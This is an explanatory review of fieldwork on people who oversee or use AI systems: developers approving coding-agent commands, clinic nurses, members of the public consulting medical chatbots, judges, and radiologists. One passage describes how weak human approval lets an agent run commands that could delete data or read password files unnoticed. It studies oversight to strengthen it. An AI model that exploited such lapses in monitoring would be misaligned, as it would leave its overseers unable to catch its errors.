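# Fieldwork on the people in the loop of AI systems and how they shape outcomes

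## Who the humans in the loop are and how fieldwork studies them

A human in the loop is a person whose review, approval, correction or rating is part of how an AI system operates or how its developers train it. Examples include a doctor who accepts or rejects a program's suggested diagnosis and a contractor who grades a chatbot's answers. Governments and companies cite these people when they argue that a system is safe to use, on the grounds that someone will catch the software's mistakes. Fieldwork researchers examine that reasoning by watching these people at work, interviewing them and going through the records they leave.

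An everyday example of a human in the loop is a software developer who gives a task to an AI agent, a system that plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan with tools such as a browser, files or code. Partway through, the agent pauses for permission to run a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), and the developer clicks to approve it. The command might delete data or read a file of passwords, and the finished code might not show it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

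A click like that formally counts as the developer overseeing the agent. Whether it made anything safer depends on what the approval was supposed to achieve, and people have used "human in the loop" to mean several things.

### What an approval is for

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages of the human in the loop. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm by noticing that the automation has gone wrong and stepping in. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person's job is to authorise consequential actions so that no machine takes them alone. In machine learning, people's labels, corrections and choices are used for further training. The user of an AI agent now has all three roles.

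When a person approves a command without reading it, the approval prevents harm only by luck. It may still count as authorisation, because the record shows that the person agreed to the command, and that person may have to answer for what follows. As feedback, it can do damage if the agent's developer later treats approvals as evidence that the agent acted well. Prevention, authorisation and feedback are easy to confuse. For example, an organisation may produce a complete record of approvals, which is evidence of authorisation, when the question was whether anybody was preventing harm.

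Oversight is the first of these jobs done properly, which means supervising a system so that someone notices its failures and corrects them. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers worked to define the idea. According to the report, effective oversight depends on the overseer's access to the relevant facts, power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The developer above can stop the command with one click but has passed up the chance to check the facts. A clerk who can see that a score is wrong but has no authority to change it has the opposite problem.

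In her seminar talk on the law, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used "in the loop" for human approval of a system's output and "on the loop" for monitoring with the option to intervene. This distinction can be hard to apply in a study of coding, where a developer can approve one command by hand and switch on automatic approval for the next.

### Reviewers, deployers and users

A reviewer is a person assigned to check a system's outputs or actions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the conditions for working with it, such as how many cases a reviewer must check per hour and whether overruling the system takes one keystroke or a written justification. A user is someone who uses a system for a task of their own. If a bank buys software that scores loan applications, the bank is the deployer and the employee who checks the scores is a reviewer. A patient who talks to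 a mental-health chatbot is a user and, as Langer and colleagues note, does not count as oversight personnel. European law likewise requires deployers to appoint competent overseers and does not place this duty on private end-users.

In practice, users are left with much of the checking anyway. Companies that sell chatbots warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend that people check anything important. Designers also build agents to request approval while they run. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the burden of oversight "currently falls almost entirely on users", which creates a conflict of interest for the developer with the shell command. She wants the feature finished, but she is also the person best placed to stop the agent from finishing it badly, and every refusal slows her down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an output should not also benefit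 from its approval, but someone working alone with a coding agent has nobody else to oversee it.

Other humans in the loop are easy to overlook because nobody describes their work as oversight. The anthropologist Nick Seaver met one of them, an engineer named Brad, at a music recommendation company he calls Whisper. Brad tuned the program that generates endless playlists, and he checked whether it worked by listening. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* traces how other people then tested a setting. A teammate would listen next, and then the whole team with its product manager. If the playlists still sounded plausible, they went out to the rest of the company and to small groups of users, who did not know that they were testing anything. If those users listened less, the product manager could reverse the change. Where a system appears to run without people, Seaver advises, "you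 just need to look for a bigger loop." But every system has a human in it if the loop is drawn large enough, so finding one does not show whether that person could catch a given error.

### Watching people and asking them

Seaver's account of Brad comes from ethnography, in which a researcher observes people in their own setting over a long period, usually also drawing on interviews and documents. An ethnographer learns what order things happen in, who is in the room, and which habits have become so ordinary that nobody would think to report them. A formal description of Whisper's algorithm would probably not have included Brad putting in his favourite artist and deciding that the result was no good. But months with one team can't show how many other teams work the same way, and a company that admits an observer may differ from those that refuse.

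Interviews are quicker than observation, and they can reveal things that an observer cannot see, such as why someone stopped checking. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. The researchers had not planned this, but non-disclosure agreements and competition between firms made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The sample also leans towards heavy users in well-resourced organisations, because the researchers argue that these people run into problems early and that everyone else probably has them worse. This is plausible, but interviews with heavy users cannot confirm it. Interviews also cannot establish whether people do what they describe.

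Surveys provide numbers that interviews lack, but they also depend on what people say about themselves. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media posts, referrals and a paid research platform, and did not claim that their sample was representative. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded most of the others because they were completed too fast to be careful. They also removed a handful in which the respondent identified as a bot or language model, and one whose written answer opened with "A strong survey response would be:". The 61% figure is therefore good evidence that the same person can review code carefully and approve actions casually, but weak evidence of how common this is among developers at large.

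Field study is the broader term, covering any study of people doing their own work in its normal setting rather than a laboratory task. It includes ethnography as well as research with no observer present, such as using a hospital's records to count how often doctors overrode an alert. Such counts can show how common a behaviour is and, with a suitable comparison, whether it changed when a system was introduced, but they seldom show why. If one doctor overrides an alert after thinking it through and another overrides the same alert out of irritation, the two entries in the records will be identical.

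### Suchman's photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman encountered the limits of these methods in the early 1980s, while studying a photocopier as a doctoral student at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Xerox had launched the large copier with an advertisement promising customers that they need only press the green button, but customers were complaining that it was too complicated. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users struggle with it. She came away sure that the problem was real, but as confused by the machine as they were. She thought interviews would not have helped much, because people reconstruct their actions after the event. If she relied on notes, other people could inspect only what she had written down, so she turned to video.

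Her colleagues had meanwhile built a help system for the copier on the theory, then standard in AI research, that people act by forming a plan and executing it. Users specified what they wanted to copy, and the program selected a plan for the job and displayed the instructions one step at a time, moving on when the copier registered a change, such as the closing of a cover. Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time, as she describes in *Plans and Situated Actions*. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on.

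She laid out the transcripts in four columns, which recorded the user actions the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, the effects users saw, and the designers' rationale for those effects. Nearly everything of interest fell into the first column, where people read an instruction aloud, argued over which part of the copier it meant, and settled on a guess. The second column held a few button presses and lid closings. Because the machine could not register the effects of some instructions, a user could misread one and still see the next display, which they would take as a sign that all was well.

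Suchman concluded that people work out how a plan applies from the situation in front of them, rather than simply executing it. This idea reached a wide readership when her book came out in 1987. She borrowed the example of a shopping list, which records how the trip should turn out but not how to find things or choose between brands. An organisation's written procedure for reviewing AI outputs is similar, so anyone who wants to know how review happens has to observe it. A log of approvals resembles the second of Suchman's four columns, because it records the click but not the reading or guessing that came before it.

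Suchman chose the study's tasks herself, though she took them from troubles she had seen in real offices, and the filming took place at the research centre. The study's reputation tends to obscure this limit. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of the book, she calls it "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" and distinguishes it from a study of ordinary work. Research in workplaces followed. Szymanski and Whalen recount that a group she started at the centre in 1989 gave ethnography a settled place there.

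### Bainbridge's operator

While Suchman's users were meeting a machine for the first time, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about experienced operators whose plant now mostly runs itself. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took her examples mostly from process industries, with some from the flight deck. She starts from the designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

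Taking over manual control requires skill, which fades without use, so an operator who has spent a year monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out, but someone who must step in at once doesn't have that time. Operators are also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average, after monitoring has given them little practice.

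Watching an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not help, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that operators cannot verify the system's decisions as they come, because engineers install it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

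Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's experiments and cases from industry, and contains no new data. Mitchell and colleagues apply its argument to AI agents, where it partly fits. Like Bainbridge's operator, a developer supervising an agent has trouble checking fast decisions in real time. But the developer's problem with attention seems different, because the operator watches a panel on which nothing happens, while the developer faces one request after another, nearly all of them harmless. Though Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, it is doubtful that clicking through permission requests counts as that kind of practice.

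An operator can fail in all these ways without trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Bainbridge's operator misses the fault because attention has lapsed, whereas a person subject to automation bias may be alert, see the mistaken suggestion and still accept it, sometimes against their own first judgement. A rest break might help the first person and do nothing for the second. A high rate of agreement with a system is weak evidence of automation bias, because a reviewer who agrees with a system that is usually right may be doing the job well. To identify the bias, a researcher needs cases in which the system is known to have been wrong. An experimenter can plant such errors, but in a hospital or an office it may take months for anyone to find out which suggestions were mistaken.

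## Why laboratory tests miss what people do with AI systems

An experimenter can plant wrong suggestions only because she also controls most other things about the test. She decides in advance who will use the system, what inputs it will receive, how much time people get and what happens to them if they make a mistake. In a workplace, the deployer sets some of these conditions, but nobody sets the rest, such as how good the light is or how many people are queuing outside.

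Studies of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, show which conditions laboratory tests hold constant. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (2019), Taly, Joseph and colleagues had nine ophthalmologists each grade 1,804 photographs of the retina, and showed them a program's predictions. The users were eye specialists, the photographs already existed, and no patient was waiting for the answer. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) came closer to practice, with 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. But these were all "gradable", meaning good enough to judge, and ungradable photographs turned out to cause much of the trouble in Thai clinics.

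### The arithmetic of a reviewed decision

Suppose a system gives advice on a yes/no question, such as whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and a reviewer makes the decision. Let a be the system's accuracy, p the share of its right advice that the reviewer accepts, and q the share of its wrong advice that she catches. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer. The reviewer and the system together are therefore right when she accepts good advice and when she rejects bad advice:

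joint accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer accepts 98% of its correct advice. If she catches half of its errors, their joint accuracy is 0.882 + 0.050, or 93.2%. If she catches one error in ten, it is 0.882 + 0.010, or 89.2%, which is lower than the system's accuracy alone. The reviewer improves on the system only when she removes more errors than she introduces. This happens when (1 − a)·q is greater than a·(1 − p), where a is the system's accuracy, p is the share of correct advice she accepts, and q is the share of errors she catches. Here she has to catch 18% of the errors just to make up for the correct advice she rejects.

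The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. At 99% accuracy, the same reviewer wrongly overrules the system in almost 2% of all cases, while the system is wrong in only 1%. Even if she caught every error, joint accuracy would be 98.0%, lower than the system's accuracy alone. Bainbridge argued that reliable automation leaves the operator with a harder job, and the formula supports a version of her point that holds even if no one's attention lapses.

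A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, measures only *a*, so it would give the system the same score in the 93.2% case and the 89.2% case.

The formula counts all errors equally, though missing a disease may be far worse than making an unnecessary referral, and a hospital might accept 89.2% if the reviewer caught the dangerous mistakes. It also ignores that, when there are more than two options, a reviewer can notice that a suggestion is wrong without knowing which option is right. Finally, it assumes that the system gives advice on every case and that a is the same in the clinic as in the test.

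### Few studies leave the laboratory

Measuring p and q requires people, and researchers seldom study them where they would use the system. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers that introduced systems built on language models, published between January 2022 and September 2024 at conferences on human-computer interaction or language processing. Thirty of the papers tested how well the system served its purpose, as opposed to its internal qualities, usually through an experiment comparing systems on a task the researchers had set. Only two studied a real deployment, one over three days of participants' ordinary lives and the other over more than six months of public use.

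The record for AI agents is similar. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) sorted 112 papers on agents for social good, a field that includes disaster response, public health and social policy. They counted 36 conceptual papers, 30 simulations, 12 tests on offline benchmarks, 11 user studies and 5 field studies, with literature reviews and mixed designs making up most of the rest. Some 28% of the papers from before 2023 reported a deployment or small-scale test, compared with 25% of the newer ones, which suggests that the novelty of the technology does not explain the shortage of fieldwork.

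These counts are rough. Nemkova and colleagues worked from titles and abstracts, and language models labeled 62 of the papers. On a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, the better of the two models agreed with a human coder about the type of evaluation 74% of the time. The true number of field studies could easily be a few higher or lower than five, but a great many labels would have to be wrong for field studies to be common. Ma and colleagues left out medical journals, which probably report more trials in clinics. But medical research is also short of realistic inputs. Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* mentions a review of language models in health care in which only 5% of the evaluations used real patient data.

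### Eye screening in Thai clinics

One of the early exceptions was a Google study of diabetic eye screening in Thailand. The country's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy every year, but there were only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google Health had a program that was meant to give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that were using the program.

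The program's designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality to keep its results accurate. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the program rejected a picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and they spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. Each image also had to be uploaded, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

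The accuracy figure, a, doesn't include any of this, and the formula has no term for it. Suppose a program rejects 20 of every 100 photographs and grades the rest with 90% accuracy. It then gives a correct result for only 72 of the 100. The quality threshold keeps the accuracy figure high but leaves the nurse to explain the extra journey to the patient.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger trial in Thailand, which measured the program's accuracy in use from December 2018 to March 2020. Across 7,651 patients, the program was 94.7% accurate for retinopathy that threatened sight, so it seems to have judged photographs about as well in the clinics as in the laboratory. The trial also referred 31.5% of patients, because they had signs of disease, poor eyesight or pictures that could not be graded. Since an accuracy figure does not reveal problems such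 as the morning queue, Beede and colleagues recommend running observation alongside accuracy trials. After their study, the Google team began working with clinic staff on new procedures, which might include training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

Beede and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not establish whether patients fared worse than they would have with a ten-week wait. The patients quite possibly fared better. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Emma Beede called her "unstoppable" with the program's help.

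### When the answer key is uncertain

The accuracy figure also depends on which answers count as right, and a laboratory test fixes those in advance. Developers call these answers "ground truth", and in medicine they usually come from experts who label each case. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a major US hospital who were evaluating five machine-learning tools. All five had performed well on the standard accuracy measures, but when the managers tried them in practice, none met their expectations.

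The managers examined the labels for an explanation. Qualified experts had provided them, but often for questions on which experts are uncertain. A label records the expert's conclusion but not the practical know-how experts use to handle that uncertainty at work. The developers had trained the tools on these conclusions alone, then tested them against more conclusions of the same kind.

In the formula, a is therefore the rate at which the system agrees with the labels. When a label is wrong, a reviewer who correctly overrules the system is recorded as rejecting good advice, so her p looks worse than it is. The problem is smaller in a test built from invented cases, since whoever writes the case also decides the answer, but such cases may be too tidy. A commentary from BMJ (2026) notes that doctors only occasionally meet a textbook example, and more often see a collection of symptoms that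 could mean several things.

Lebovitz and her co-authors studied one hospital and five products that predate the current generation of language models, so their result cannot show how often AI tools fall short of expectations. But it gives deployers a reason to ask who labelled the test cases, and how sure those people were, before asking about the score.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

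The clearest measurement of the gap in performance between a system alone and a system used by a person comes from a randomised experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

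Each participant was randomly assigned to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. A control group using web search instead chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of identifying a relevant condition.

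The transcripts show that the models often missed relevant conditions because people did not describe the case fully. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added any more symptoms. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when they were tested alone. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

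More correct answers were lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions. People named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models had mentioned one in at least 65.7%, so at most about half of the conversations with a relevant suggestion led to a relevant answer. This is the study's closest estimate of p, and it is far below 0.98. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some of the symptoms and used them to check the chatbot's answer, which is a sensible way to raise q.

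The user writes the input, so she affects a as well as p and q. In a benchmark, the input is already a complete and well-organised description. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and found scores above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, which would be a much cheaper way to test a chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their scores on conditions were also unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. When choosing a course of action, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real people's answers varied much more.

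The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether people using them would do better. A better model might ask more questions, which would help with the missing information. Developers have only begun to examine whether better models do this with real patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, March 2026) describes Google's first steps towards assessing its medical chatbot with a Boston hospital.

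### Benchmarks and users disagree about coding agents

Benchmarks for AI agents tend to leave out the user. They set a well-specified task, let the agent finish it without feedback, and check the result. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with the opinions of people who were using a coding agent for their own work. The study's method, PULSE, ran on the platform of OpenHands, an open-source agent, and covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. The platform randomly assigned each new conversation a version of the agent. Whenever the agent stopped working, the user could rate it from one to five stars.

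Chen and colleagues found that users rated the agent 7.83% lower when it ran on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven coding-related benchmarks they looked at. When they sorted the sessions into seven types of task to match the benchmarks, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four. Benchmark results and user ratings differed most for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower. For repairing automated build-and-test pipelines, GPT-5 did much better on both measures.

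Chen and colleagues report a weak overall negative correlation between the two measures, but it is too uncertain to rely on. They give it as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, while the seven pairs of differences in their table yield about +0.3. With seven data points, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. The disagreement between the measures on particular types of task is better evidence, though some of those comparisons rest on as few as 35 ratings.

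Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up sooner. Fewer messages could also mean that the agent needed less correction, but users of GPT-5 also sent finished code to their shared repositories 16% less often, which fits better with giving up.

Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and those came from people who wrote more messages than average. To use the other sessions, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings and corrected its predictions against the real ones. This narrowed the margins of error by about 40%, but it assumes that people who rate and people who don't would judge the same session alike. A rating also measures satisfaction, not correctness. A developer may give five stars to code with a security hole she hasn't noticed, so PULSE does not estimate q. It does show that benchmark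 rankings are a poor guide to which model people will find useful in their own work.

### Field testing and the case for the laboratory

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose a field test that falls between benchmarks and workplace use. They distinguish a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, such as changes in how people behave after months of use, and argue that benchmarks can measure only the outputs. In the proposed tests, hundreds or thousands of people would use a system in several sessions over days or weeks and report what they did as a result. Evaluators would randomly assign people to conditions and later review their conversations.

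The position paper by Schwartz and colleagues contains no results. The field tests they propose would take place under semi-controlled conditions in what they call a simulated sandbox, so they would not count as field studies. Thousands of participants would type things that no test designer would think of, and the tests would give habits time to form. But mistakes would still have few consequences for participants, and a sandbox would probably have a good internet connection. Schwartz and colleagues concede that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for such tests, and that work on context has a reputation for being slow and expensive.

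Laboratory experiments do have advantages over observation. Experimenters know which suggestions are wrong, so they can measure p and q directly. They can also change one feature of a system, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in results to that feature. Bean and colleagues could blame the interaction with the chatbot because they had assigned chatbots at random. If they had surveyed patients who chose to consult chatbots, any difference might have come from the kind of people who make that choice.

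How well this defence holds up depends partly on the participants. Bean and colleagues recruited them through an online platform and paid them £2.25 each. None had the symptoms they were describing, and the researchers acknowledge that the study left out urgency and stress. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone summarising a paragraph, or might panic and describe it worse. The control group was also paid £2.25 each and had no symptoms, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves. But the comparison could also change if getting good advice from a chatbot takes more effort than searching the web, because people who are really ill would presumably make that effort more often.

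Experiments in much of the field are also too small. Of the 39 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed, only five had more than 30 participants. Of the 13 from language-processing conferences that tested with users, only three recruited experts in the relevant subject. Small samples are especially bad for measuring q, because a good system makes few errors for anyone to catch. If twelve people each see 20 suggestions from a system that is 90% accurate, the experimenter can expect 24 wrong suggestions. If the participants catch half of them, the margin of error on q is about 20 percentage points either way. The experimenter could make the system wrong more often, but participants who see many errors may become suspicious, and she would then be measuring how they treat a worse system than the one she set out to study.

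Artificial tasks weaken the defence in another way, because p and q are not fixed traits of a reviewer. They are likely to change with the length of the queue and with what happens to reviewers who wrongly overrule the system. An experiment can show that time pressure lowers q, but someone has to visit a clinic to find out how much time pressure there is.

Random assignment is also possible outside a laboratory. Chen and colleagues randomised thousands of conversations among people doing their own work, but had no record of which outputs were right. The Thai screening trial had one, because retinal specialists re-read every image as a safety measure. Comparing such readings with what nurses did on the program's advice would give p and q for real patients. But the readings would take up specialists' time, and the program was used because specialists were scarce.

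## How professionals use, ignore or override a system's advice

Professionals who get advice from a system usually already have their own view, as a radiologist does after reading a scan or a judge does after hearing a case. To use the advice, they have to notice it, compare it with their own judgement and decide how much weight to give it. Some also adjust the system's inputs until the advice suits them. Field researchers have seen the process break down at each of these points, including noticing the advice. In Pennsylvania, several judges had to ask a visiting researcher where on the form it appeared. A laboratory study would probably miss this, since people who have agreed to test a system will at least look at it.

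### Decoupling in newsrooms and courts

In *Algorithms in practice*, Angèle Christin (2017) uses "decoupling" to mean a gap between a system's intended and actual effects that arises when people don't use it as their organisation meant them to. She compared web journalism with criminal justice. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then began gathering material on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France.

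Programs such as Chartbeat count an article's visitors and measure how long they stay. The newsrooms' managers had these programs installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their own numbers. Some writers never opened the programs, and a few avoided them on principle. One called looking at the figures "kind of stressful".

The courts had risk assessment tools, which use a defendant's criminal history and social background to estimate the chance of a new offence or a missed court date. Supporters hoped the tools would relieve overcrowded jails by identifying low-risk people whom judges could release. But many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools, and some doubted their reliability because private companies had built them for profit. A former prosecutor told Christin they would rather look at "actual behaviors".

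Christin found the same tactics in both places. Foot-dragging means appearing to go along with a system while using it as little as possible. Gaming means manipulating a system to get a desired result, and open critique means arguing that the system is bad. Only open critique is easy to see from outside. If a judge never reads the score, the file still contains one. If an official shapes the inputs to fit a decision she has already made, the score in the file will even match her decision.

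Brayne and Christin later compared legal professionals with police officers and found similar resistance, including data obfuscation, or spoiling a system's data to make it useless. They trace the resistance to fears of losing skills and of closer surveillance by managers. They also argue that predictive tools move discretion within an organisation rather than remove it, making it harder to see and to hold anyone accountable for. Schwarting and Ulbricht describe quieter resistance among judges, who play down a score's importance and keep it apart from their legal reasoning.

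Resentment is probably only part of the explanation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), another study of criminal courts, relates officials' use of the scores to the demands of their jobs. Officials have too many cases and too few resources, and they work under public scrutiny. They are also legally expected to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they can. An official facing these demands could have good reason to rely on a score in one case and discount it in the next.

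Decoupling can help or harm defendants, depending on whether professionals should have given the score more attention. Christin's fieldwork shows that decoupling happens, but not whether it made decisions worse.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss (2023) studied an extreme case involving a risk assessment tool for judges in Pennsylvania. The state's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop the tool in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. The tool adds up points for things like age and previous convictions to give a total from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, for example, and one over 49 gets none.

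Judges never see the total. After receiving more than 100 public testimonies about the tool, nearly all hostile, the commission removed the most controversial parts. Judges now see a small box on the sentencing form that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence investigation report, which might persuade the judge to choose an alternative sentence.

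The tool could therefore affect a sentence only if the judge noticed the box, ordered a report because of it, and learned something from the report. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting their decision to order a report. The judges had settled habits about when to order reports and did not want to change them. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, in many counties because they contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. One judge did not believe the tool was in use in the county and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

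Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than average, so the others may well have used this one even less. The commission's data also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss discloses that she takes part in campaigns against such technology, so it matters more that the commission's data agree with her interviews.

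Her explanation of why judges neglected the tool is more open to dispute. Researchers often attribute such neglect to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software's advice for lack of confidence in it. Pruss thinks this played a secondary part, as did the fears that Brayne and Christin describe. Interviewees tended to raise doubts about the tool's predictions late in the interviews, when she asked about concerns, and a narrow majority of the judges supported using risk tools somewhere in the criminal process. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools preferred the more detailed assessment that the county already used. Pruss mainly blames differences between counties in how they use the reports, the commission's compromises, and poor communication with judges. As an example of the poor communication, one judge was attending an online training session in the background during the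 interview.

Fear of losing discretion may have mattered more than the interviews suggest, since the reason a person gives first is not necessarily the most important one. Nine of the 15 judges volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, and each thought this applied to other judges.

Following the tool's advice could also have harmed defendants. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant who would have received a minor sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks on a computer program's recommendation.

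### Radiologists who disagreed with the software

The Pennsylvania judges mostly didn't look at the advice, whereas radiologists in three departments of Urbanside, a pseudonym for a large US teaching hospital, looked at it routinely but responded in very different ways. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent over 500 hours there across ten months, starting in January 2019, and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses by 40 radiologists. The radiologists were also training students and often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could hear much of it without asking.

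All three departments had tools based on neural networks, with good published results. In each department, the radiologist formed her own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed. None of the tools' results came with an explanation.

The chest radiologists looked for lung nodules, small white spots that may be cancer. A CT scan consists of many images, each showing a thin slice of the body, and can contain hundreds of harmless white spots. The tool drew circles around suspected nodules. When it circled something the radiologist had not marked, she zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, since a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. She might also change the contrast or look up an older scan. One doctor found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the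 other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices". The chest radiologists valued the tool. When it broke down one afternoon, one of them put a case aside and phoned a technician, then reluctantly finished without it.

Radiologists in the breast imaging department each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool marked many areas that they had not. They usually dismissed these after a glance, often because they had already judged the areas harmless. They also disregarded the tool when it did not mark something that worried them.

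The paediatric radiologists were estimating bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child for delayed growth. They compared one X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has a standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave its answer in years and months, such as 11 years 8 months, and the radiologists did not know how it could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same X-ray and book again, and they rarely changed their minds.

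In published tests, the bone age tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a case was "normal" or "abnormal" over 95% of the time. At Urbanside, its age estimates roughly matched the radiologists' in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right, because the normal range is wide enough that the tool and a radiologist can differ about a child's bone age and still agree that it is normal. But radiologists could not have predicted from the first figure how often they would disagree with the tool about age.

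Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to interrogate a tool when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other rich evidence to check it against. The chest radiologists worried about missing nodules, and the tool's circle showed them a place they could examine in several ways. The breast radiologists struggled less to find an abnormality than to decide whether it was malignant, and an unexplained mark probably helped less with that decision.

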